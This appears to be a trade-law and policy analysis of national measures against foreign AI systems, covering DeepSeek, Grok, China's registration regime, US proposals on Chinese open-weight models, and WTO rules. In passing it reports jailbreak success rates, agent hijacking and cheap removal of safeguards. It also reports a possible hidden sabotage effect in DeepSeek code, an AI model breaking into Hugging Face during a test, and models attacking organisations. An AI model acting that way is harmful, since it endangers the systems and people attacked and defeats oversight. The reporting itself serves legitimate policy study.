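Italy acted against DeepSeek within days of the Chinese company's chatbot topping app-store charts in January 2025. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, asked which personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found the answer wholly insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

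Italy acted on privacy grounds under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people inside it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had used the same powers against the American company OpenAI in March 2023, ordering it to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned about four weeks later. That precedent makes it hard to argue that Italy singled out China.

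Berlin's data-protection commissioner took a softer approach in June 2025. After DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw its app or bring its data transfers to China into line with EU law, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Because the companies would make that decision, another government would have little to challenge at the WTO. South Korea is the clearest example of a company regaining access by fixing the problem. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's recommendation and resumed them in late April after changing its privacy terms.

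Several governments also removed DeepSeek from their own devices. Australia ordered its federal agencies to do so in February 2025, citing security. Trade law barely restricts such orders, because the GATS exempts services that governments buy for their own use from its main market-opening duties, much as the GATT does for goods.

These measures affected the app and the data it sent to China, but Europeans could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models. In the United States, the dispute over Chinese AI now centres on such models.

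### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The blocks on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, came closer to being based purely on values. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online platforms to keep prohibited content off their services, and described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had sent notices to X and xAI, and that the companies' responses relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

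After X restricted the editing of images of real people, Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, ending a block of about two weeks. Indonesia lifted its block of about three weeks on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises. Neither government objected to Grok being American.

A GATS complaint might have failed for lack of a relevant commitment in Indonesia's or Malaysia's schedule. The equal-treatment argument would have been about whether other image generators produced the same material without being blocked. The two governments could have replied that Grok was unusual because it published the results directly on a large social network. A narrowly targeted measure is easier to defend if the government can show that the target behaved differently from its competitors.

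### China's registration of chatbots

China has kept foreign chatbots out for longer than any of these governments, and its rules do not mention foreign origin as a ground for refusal. Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that use a model only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The measures require content to reflect "core socialist values" and also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The grounds therefore include safety, values and security.

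Under a technical document that China's standards committee published in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those that it ought to answer. The document also directs companies that build a public service on someone else's foundation model to use a registered one. This prevents a Chinese start-up from getting around the rules by putting its own name on a foreign model.

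By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services, overwhelmingly from Chinese developers. A foreign company could in theory apply, but it would have to accept Chinese content rules and satisfy telecoms licensing rules that favour local partners. Apple, which built ChatGPT into its phones elsewhere, turned to the Chinese company Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China. The measures also allow the authorities to use technical means to block foreign services that break the rules. The websites of ChatGPT and several other Western chatbots were already unreachable from the mainland without special software.

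The exclusion is partly mutual, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. This helps explain why nobody has tested China's regime at the WTO. A complainant would probably rely on the explicit GATS rule that formally identical treatment can still breach national treatment if it tilts competition against foreigners. The outcome might then depend on whether a chatbot is classified as a data processing service or an online information service, both of which are plausible. When China joined the WTO, it promised open cross-border supply of data processing services but tied online information services to joint ventures with Chinese companies.

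### Which exclusions can end

The measures differ most in what the excluded company would have to change.

| Measure | Where it acts | Main stated ground | What would end the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule | Import, sale and robotaxi services | Security | New suppliers or owners, or an authorisation |
| US drone listing | Radio authorisation of new models | Security | Production in the United States, or an exemption |
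| US TikTok law | App stores and hosting | Security | Sale to other owners |
| Italy's DeepSeek order | Processing of personal data | Privacy | Compliance with the GDPR |
| Indonesian and Malaysian Grok blocks | Internet access | Values | Effective limits on sexual deepfakes |
| China's registration rules | Launch of public services | Values and security | Passing the assessment and registering |

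The American measures are origin-based bans. They apply because of the country or company behind a system, so changing the code does not lift them. The Italian, Indonesian and Malaysian measures are conduct-based bans, which respond to what a system or its operator does, and the company can usually end them by changing that conduct. China's rules are formally conduct-based, but for most foreign developers they work much like an origin-based ban.

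This difference doesn't settle whether a measure is lawful. Italy's order could still count as a "zero quota" under *US–Gambling* if it shut a foreign service out of a listed sector, though the general exceptions for services explicitly include privacy. A temporary block gives the other government little reason to sue, because a WTO panel takes a year or more to report, far longer than Malaysia's block on Grok lasted. Complaints are more likely over the permanent bans, where more trade is at stake and the company has no other remedy.

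### Why the Entity List is a different tool

Reports that Washington has "blacklisted" a Chinese AI company usually refer to the Entity List, which BIS also runs. A company that wants to send American goods, software or technology to a listed entity needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. The requirement also covers some foreign-made products that contain or derive from American technology. The list doesn't forbid Americans to buy from the companies on it.

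In October 2019, for example, BIS added the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, along with several Chinese AI companies, to the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The listing was an attempt to cut the companies off from American chips and software, and American shops could still sell Hikvision cameras. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new models, at least for security-related uses, through the Covered List, which it later applied to drones. For a face-recognition camera like the one in Case A, the FCC's rule was therefore the exclusion measure.

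The Entity List does not stop people from downloading a listed developer's AI models, because a download sends nothing American to the developer. BIS listed Zhipu, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that anyone can still download the weights of Zhipu's newest model, which the US standards institute NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. An American company would need a licence to send Zhipu controlled technology, for example to help improve the model.

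The listing can still discourage customers. Banks and large companies often avoid listed firms altogether, and a buyer may be unable to send a faulty device back for repair without a licence. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* treats such export barriers as a way to deny a foreign programme its inputs, or to keep a country's own citizens from helping it. China could challenge the Entity List under Article XI of the GATT, at least for goods, but winning would not open the American market to any foreign AI system.

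## The American dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

No American law stops a private company from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, modifying it and building a product on it. Since January 2025, politicians and officials have proposed measures ranging from prison sentences to a notice on a company's website. As of early December 2026, none of these measures applied to private companies in general.

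### From an import ban to a website notice

The first and broadest proposal was the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot topped the app-store charts. It would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The ban would cover anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and the bill's definition of AI includes software that uses computation to aid decisions, so even a Chinese spreadsheet program might qualify. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, with fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies, according to TechInformed (2025).

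TechInformed interpreted the bill as outlawing downloads of DeepSeek's R1 model. Hawley probably intended that, but the bill defines "export" and leaves "importation" undefined. After *ClearCorrect*, a defendant could argue that a download is not an import. The government would answer that intellectual property is not a physical good, so Congress must have meant to include transmissions. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill could damage the American lead it was meant to protect. Congress has not passed the bill.

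Officials also worked on measures narrower than a ban. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Americans could still have used DeepSeek's models if the company had been listed. Officials also considered a security advisory against Chinese models and drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. They paused both after colleagues objected to the effect on the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, citing Axios.

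The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI revived the debate when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training on its outputs. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the release dates left too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the responses officials floated, including a national emergency declaration, a ban in government systems, disclosure rules and applying export controls to imports. It also describes a letter in which 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon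 signed later, but Anthropic did not.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA assessed in a joint advisory that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with their government's awareness. This added a theft argument to the safety argument, and the two require different remedies. Distillation harms the American developer whose outputs a rival copied, but does not by itself make the resulting model more dangerous to its users.

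Two House committees published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. They also found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

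The chairmen's proposals are nevertheless much narrower than Hawley's ban. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. They also include a standard for tracing where models come from and an American open-weight programme.

The administration was then considering an even milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but the Chinese embassy still objected. No such rule had appeared by early December.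 One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

### What the American tests found

The main public evidence on risk comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards institute NIST. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It then published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu, and a joint study with the UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

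| Chinese model | What the testers measured | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests it answered after a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals) | 94% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | How often an agent followed an attacker's malicious instructions | 12 times the American rate | Frontier models |
| GLM-5.2 | Score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks | 21% | 57% (Anthropic's Mythos Preview) |
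| Kimi K3 | Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 (most capable models) |
| Kimi K3 | Flaws it exploited to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average (most capable models) |

The results for Chinese models' safeguards are mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under public jailbreaks, and none of the published hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused to develop an exploit when the request had no obviously criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

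People draw some conclusions from these evaluations that the evaluations cannot support. The simulated network had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty for the attacker. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than querying the developer's online service, so its findings apply more to a downloaded model (Case C) than to a chatbot served from China (Case B). It also left the model's built-in safeguards intact, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. The House committees cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Refusal scores are therefore useful for judging the risk from careless users but of very little use for judging the risk from determined criminals.

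CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, whose developers can keep filtering requests on their own servers. An American open-weight model of similar ability would also lose its safeguards after a cheap modification. The comparison therefore can't separate the risk of Chinese origin from the risk of publishing weights at all, and an origin-based ban addresses only the first.

These scores also wouldn't reveal a hidden backdoor unless a tester happened to trigger it. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. That is worrying for a company using the model to write software, though the test doesn't show whether the cause is sabotage or an accidental effect of political training.

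Newer models have made some of the figures outdated. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). How far it trails closed models depends on the measure. Barry's estimate for open-weight models is six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The House chairmen argue that it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month lead, because an American developer judged Zhipu's model comparable at building exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

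### Ban, test or compete

Supporters of a ban worry most about who controls the developer. Hawley's office described the bill as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The security argument has a precedent in the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Commerce reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, so good performance did not show that its software was safe. The same reasoning applies to an AI model if its developer could plant something that no test would find.

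The other argument for acting early is the risk of dependence. The committees point out that models derived from a Chinese one can spread through other products with their origin undisclosed, which makes them harder to trace than a radio mast. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so today's cheap supply may not last. Even so, most of the politicians who want restrictions would start with government purchases. Cotton (2026), the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, notes that the Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and wants to extend the ban to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors. He argues that this would also create demand for American alternatives.

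A second group would test every capable model, whoever made it. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access depend on assessments of the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Its best argument is that the dangers don't depend on the developer's nationality, which it supports with American examples. An OpenAI model had recently broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. China would also find it hard to call a neutral test unreasonable, because it screens chatbots before their public release.

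Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, proposes testing as a step towards restrictions. It predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, and argues that published results would persuade allies who might dismiss a ban without them as protectionism. It estimates that a proper testing programme would cost about $60 million a year.

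It is hard to decide what a safety test for open-weight models should require. If the test counts only the safeguards the developer shipped, a model can pass and then be made dangerous with a few thousand dollars of modification. If it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards, every sufficiently capable open-weight model fails, including American ones. The second test reflects the risk more accurately, but it would amount to a ban on publishing powerful models. Anthropic says it opposes a blanket ban on open weights. It favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and measures to stop Chinese companies distilling American ones.

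Opponents of a ban stress that a company can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending anything to China. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens (roughly, pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by using Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

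Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, a closed American model misclassified the request as attempted hacking and refused it. The staff then used GLM-5.2, running on their own servers, to analyse the intrusion.

This position is weakest on timing. Its supporters want American companies to win customers back with better open models, but the House ranking suggests that American open models are well behind, and Chinese developers can sustain losses with state support. Cotton and the House chairmen also want to build American rivals, so the camps disagree mainly about whether to limit Chinese models in the meantime. Washington is also trying to slow Chinese developers' progress. In November 2026 it issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*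 (2026).

### Enforcing a ban on a file

Suppose Congress did pass a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Its effect would differ at each stage between the developer and the final user.

At the first stage, the download, the government could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the files, which would stop casual users. But copies are already on mirror sites and file-sharing networks, and a person with a virtual private network can appear to be in another country. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that a company alleging theft should seek an exclusion order from the International Trade Commission, but under *ClearCorrect* the Commission cannot issue one for a downloaded file.

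A ban would be hard to enforce once a company has copied the weights to an American server, because it can run them on a network with no outside connection, where regulators cannot see which model is in use. There may also be no payment to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The government would depend on audits, whistleblowers and the company's honesty. That might be enough for large firms, whose lawyers will not risk criminal penalties to keep using a customer-service bot. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought it could replace most of them almost immediately, although one would take up to six months.

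A ban would also have to address derivatives under other names. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models, which became public only when an independent developer worked it out. Companies also retrain models on their own data, compress them or use them to teach smaller ones. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Congress would have to decide when such a model stops being Chinese, and any threshold based on the amount of retraining would reward companies for doing just enough to cross it. The "bill of materials" that the House chairmen propose, a list of the models inside a product, would help honest sellers comply, but a dishonest seller could leave the Chinese model off the list.

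Congress would need to change the connected-vehicle rule's exemption for older software before using it in a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Unchanged, the exemption would allow nearly every copy already in the country, because a downloaded model needs no maintenance from its developer.

A ban would work best against hosting firms. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up nearly three terabytes even at one byte per parameter, and running it needs far more computing power than most people or small companies own. They rent access from cloud providers, which are few, easy to identify and anxious to keep government contracts. Moonshot's licence would also make a ban easier to enforce, because it requires any company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The government can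 prohibit such agreements.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* therefore recommends targeting hosts under the Commerce Department's authority over information and communications technology, which the department also used for the car rule. Commerce could name particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a category of models, as it did with cars. A company could still host a restricted model through a foreign subsidiary, though cloud providers' identity checks would make that harder.

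A ban enforced in this way could sharply reduce ordinary commercial use, and with it the risks of dependence and insecure code. It would do far less to stop attackers, who can download the weights abroad and have no reason to obey it. The House chairmen cite a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but an American import ban would not have prevented them.

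### Free speech and the emergency-powers law

The quickest legal route to a ban would be another order under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind both the car rule and the failed 2020 orders against TikTok. The main obstacle is the Berman amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exemption covers publications, films, CD-ROMs and other such materials in any format. In the TikTok cases, the government argued that it was only regulating business transactions, but the judges thought the word "indirectly" covered the orders' effect on the videos.

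It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials. A company that wants to keep using them would describe them as recorded information that people copy freely, like a CD-ROM. The government would call them software that performs tasks, closer to a car's driving system than to a film, and Commerce evidently did not think the exemption protected Kaspersky's antivirus program. The Treasury's sanctions rules also exclude from the exemption works that are not fully created at the time of the transaction. Under those rules, a downloaded model may have a stronger claim to protection than a chatbot, because the model is a complete file and the chatbot's answers have not yet been generated. A Commerce rule against hosting firms would also rest on IEEPA and would face the same objection.

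Congress can avoid the Berman amendment by passing a separate law, as it did with TikTok. Such a law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects Americans' freedom to receive foreign speech as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. A ban on Chinese models because they repeat Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square would closely resemble that law.

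The TikTok ruling gives Congress limited support for a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because the app could collect Americans' data for China. An open-weight model on an American server sends no data to its developer, and the House committees accept that local hosting greatly reduces this risk. Congress would need another justification, such as insecure code or help with cyberattacks. A court might accept these harms as a reason to regulate because they come from what a model does rather than the opinions it expresses. But it would probably ask why the law covered harmless Chinese models and exempted equally capable American ones. Published test results would help the government answer that question.

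Courts have also not settled whether model weights are speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The analogy between weights and source code is weaker because nobody can read ideas directly from trillions of numbers, although researchers do publish and study weights.

The milder measures face weaker legal limits. The government has wide freedom to choose the software it buys, and courts generally let it require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. A required website notice naming the models a company uses would probably survive a court challenge if it stuck to the facts. Informal pressure is legally riskier. According to Tom's Hardware, officials hoped that public campaigns and the threat of Entity List action would lead companies to drop Chinese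 models without a formal ban. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies, but courts often have trouble distinguishing persuasion from coercion.

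## Bans by country of origin and bans by failed safety test

A government that wants to keep out the open-weight model in Case C can ban every model from country X or every model that fails safety test T, whoever made it. Both bans may exclude the same model, but the country ban breaches several trade law duties and is lawful only if an exception applies, while a well-drafted test ban may breach none.

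If a panel treats the downloaded weights as a good, the two rules fare roughly like this:

| Obligation | "No models from country X" | "No model that fails test T" |
|---|---|---|
| Article XI of the GATT | Breach if it stops imports | No breach if domestic models face the same test |
| Most-favoured-nation rule | Breach | Breach if the test falls harder on one member's like models than on another's |
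| National treatment | Breach if it stops sales | Breach if the test falls harder on foreign models than on like domestic ones |
| TBT Agreement | Probably does not apply | Applies, and the test must be even-handed and no stricter than necessary |

The country-of-origin ban fails quickly because the panel doesn't have to compare any models. When a measure separates products only by origin, panels presume that both groups include like products.

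In 2016 the Appellate Body held that a panel should not have presumed likeness when it reviewed Argentina's measures against service suppliers from countries that did not share tax information with it, because Argentina had sorted countries by their cooperation. A state that banned models from countries whose laws can force developers to help the intelligence services could try the same argument. The complainant would then have to prove that the banned and permitted models are like, which should not be hard for two chatbots of similar ability.

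### What makes two products "like"

A ban that only treats unlike products differently breaches neither of the equal-treatment rules. Panels still judge whether products are like by their physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and tariff classification, criteria that go back to a 1970 GATT report on border taxes. The Appellate Body treats likeness as a question of how far the products compete with one another in the importing country's market.

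*EC–Asbestos* (2001) is the most encouraging precedent for a safety test. Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, and the panel found asbestos fibres to be "like" the safer fibres that replaced them in cement. It thought the cancer risk was relevant only to the health exception. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a fibre that causes cancer differs physically from one that doesn't, and buyers care about the difference. Canada had not proved that the fibres were "like", so its national treatment claim failed and France did not need an exception.

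A model that fails test T is a harder case than asbestos. Asbestos endangers the people who handle it, so they have a reason to avoid it. A model that readily writes attack code mostly endangers other people, and its user may find it as good as a safer model, or better. On physical properties, a panel could count the model's behaviour as a difference, but the difference is small if a cheap modification can remove the safeguards of the model that passed. On end uses, both models write text and code. Tariff classification is little help, because hardly any country has a heading for downloads. On consumer tastes, the complainant could point out that DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models easily, which is evidence that the models compete as like products.

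The same criteria can be used to test the claim in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that products which undermine fundamental rights may not be like products which don't. Suppose a surveillance app and a harmless one offer the same videos. Their end use is the same for the user. Their code differs, but mostly in functions the user never sees, and a hidden function can't affect anybody's choice. Some users who learn about the surveillance will leave and others will stay. The Appellate Body held in *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012) that products can be like even if only some consumers see them as substitutes, so the users who stay are probably enough to make the two apps like products. It has also said that a government's reasons for regulating matter in deciding likeness only as far as they are reflected in the competition between the products. The government's own moral objection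 therefore has to be considered under the exceptions.

The claim is stronger for professional buyers. A law firm would not treat an app that copies its files abroad as a substitute for one that doesn't, and a defending state could document this with purchasing rules and contracts.

Even if two models are "like", the complainant must also show that the test treats foreign models as a group worse than like domestic ones as a group. If a country's own open-weight models fail test T about as often as imported ones, the test doesn't discriminate, however many imports it stops.

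A rule can discriminate without naming a country. In 2009 the European Union banned seal products, with an exception for those from traditional Inuit hunts. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified, while nearly all of Canada's and Norway's did not. When Canada and Norway challenged the ban, the EU argued that the distinction served a legitimate purpose. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014) the Appellate Body held that this was not a defense under the GATT's equal-treatment articles, and that the EU had to justify the distinction under the general exceptions. If most Chinese models fail a safety test and most American ones pass, a government may therefore have to justify the test under those exceptions, even if the rule doesn't mention country of origin.

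### Rules about how a model was made

Test T applies to the finished model. Governments also want rules about how developers make models, and trade lawyers have argued about such rules since the early 1990s, when the United States banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. A GATT panel reasoned in 1991 that national treatment covers rules about products as such, and that the way a fleet catches tuna does not change the tuna as a product. GATT members never adopted the report, but lawyers still distinguish production methods that leave a trace in the product from those that don't. A ban based on a method that leaves no trace usually treats like products differently, so it usually needs an exception.

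Critics of the distinction point out that the GATT's text doesn't contain it, and that shoppers who care about dolphins may see the two tins as different products. Many developing countries defend the distinction because they fear that rich importers would otherwise use market access to dictate how other countries fish, farm and pay workers.

Training leaves a very large trace in an AI model, because it produces the model's weights. A model trained to avoid certain political topics avoids them, and a tester can measure this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended its AI Act, keeps the requirement that developers train, validate and test high-risk AI systems on data that meet quality criteria. This requirement governs a production method, but its purpose is to make the product behave better.

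Other facts about training are harder to place:

- A ban on backdoors concerns the product in principle. Because tests can miss them, the state would in practice have to judge the developer, which brings it back towards an origin-based ban.
- Distillation may produce the same behaviour as training on licensed data, so a tester might find no trace of it.
- The pay of the people who labelled the data, the source of the electricity and the legality of the chips normally leave no trace at all.
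- The amount of computation is a proxy. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but two models with equal abilities can fall on different sides of that line.

No panel has applied the distinction to software. A government would have a stronger case if it set requirements for the model's behaviour wherever tests can measure it, and regulated how the model is made only to cover what tests miss.

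### What the TBT Agreement requires of a safety test

The TBT Agreement covers technical regulations, which are documents that set mandatory product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". These characteristics can include the absence of something, and in *EC–Asbestos* the Appellate Body accepted that a rule against products containing asbestos was a technical regulation. A rule that no model may answer more than a set share of dangerous requests fits this description well. The procedure for checking a model against the rule is a conformity assessment, which has separate duties under Article 5. For instance, a government may not give foreign developers worse access to the test than domestic ones, so a single overbooked laboratory that served local companies first would be a problem.

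Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement repeats the most-favoured-nation and national treatment duties for technical regulations. Because the agreement has no list of general exceptions, the Appellate Body reads Article 2.1 more leniently than the GATT's equivalent duties. A regulation may disadvantage imports if the disadvantage stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction that the government draws even-handedly.

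*US–Clove Cigarettes* shows how a government can fail this requirement. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes because they attract young smokers. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which made up about a quarter of the American market and came almost entirely from American factories. The United States argued that banning menthol might overwhelm the health system with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does, and smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes. The United States lost because of the exemption, although nobody doubted its right to fight youth smoking.

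Safety tests for AI are prone to exemptions of this kind. Suppose a country whose own companies sell closed models applies test T only to open-weight ones. If users can trick the closed models into giving the same dangerous answers, the exemption closely resembles the one for menthol. The country would reply that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and correct the model afterwards, while nobody can recall published weights. That is a better answer than the American one because it identifies a real difference in risk.

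A government that loses under Article 2.1 can often repair its rule. In *US–Tuna II*, Mexico challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label, which set stricter conditions for tuna from the Pacific waters where Mexican boats fished than for tuna from other waters, even though nets kill dolphins in those waters too. Mexico won in 2012. The United States kept the label but tightened the conditions for other waters and matched them to the risk to dolphins, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rule in 2018. By the same logic, a state could apply stricter tests to more capable AI models as long as it based the differences on risk.

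Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. Legitimate objectives include human health or safety, the prevention of deceptive practices, and national security. A panel weighs how much the rule contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences of not achieving the objective would be. It then compares the rule with alternatives that the complainant proposes. For Case C, a complainant might suggest duties on hosting companies or warnings to users. The ban would be easier to defend because nobody can recall the file, but harder to defend because people could easily download a copy abroad. No claim under Article 2.2 has succeeded before the Appellate Body.

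Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. In *EC–Sardines* (2002), the EU lost under this article because it had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard allowed other countries' fish to carry the name with a qualifier. Under Article 2.5, panels presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with an international standard. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) points out that this presumption covers technical regulations but not conformity assessment. A country could therefore copy an international limit on dangerous answers and still have to defend how it measures them.

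A body's standards count as international only if the body is open to all WTO members. In *US–Tuna II* the Appellate Body disregarded a dolphin agreement that countries could join only by invitation, and a standard that a few allied governments draw up among themselves could face the same objection. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are open enough. Azevedo counted 31 published AI standards from their joint committee in August 2024, with 36 more in development. The standards cover subjects such as terminology, risk management and how a company should run its AI work. Governments keep a good deal of freedom, because an ISO management standard doesn't specify how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

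Countries have few agreed tests for AI systems. *Position* (2026) argues that, without harmonised technical standards, one country may classify a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so developers pay for duplicate assessments. It proposes machine-readable formats for describing AI risk, modelled on ISO standards, to work alongside national laws. It also warns that standards can themselves become trade barriers when established companies capture them or small firms can't afford to comply.

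Two smaller duties would be awkward for AI regulators. Article 2.12 requires a government to leave a reasonable interval, normally at least six months, between publishing a technical regulation and applying it, unless the delay would defeat the regulation's purpose. The United States also broke this rule in *US–Clove Cigarettes*, by leaving only three months. There is an exception for urgent problems of safety, health or national security. Under Article 5.2.7, when a product is modified, any new assessment must be limited to what is needed for confidence that the product still complies. A developer that updates its driving software every few weeks could invoke this rule against a regulator that demanded the full test each time.

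### Whether the agreement reaches a chatbot

The TBT Agreement applies to goods, so it covers the camera in Case A and the car in Case D, along with their software. It doesn't cover a chatbot that a company serves from abroad. It covers the downloaded weights in Case C only if they are goods, which is unsettled. Azevedo lists this question among the open problems, but notes that WTO members already notify the TBT Committee of their AI rules and question one another about them.

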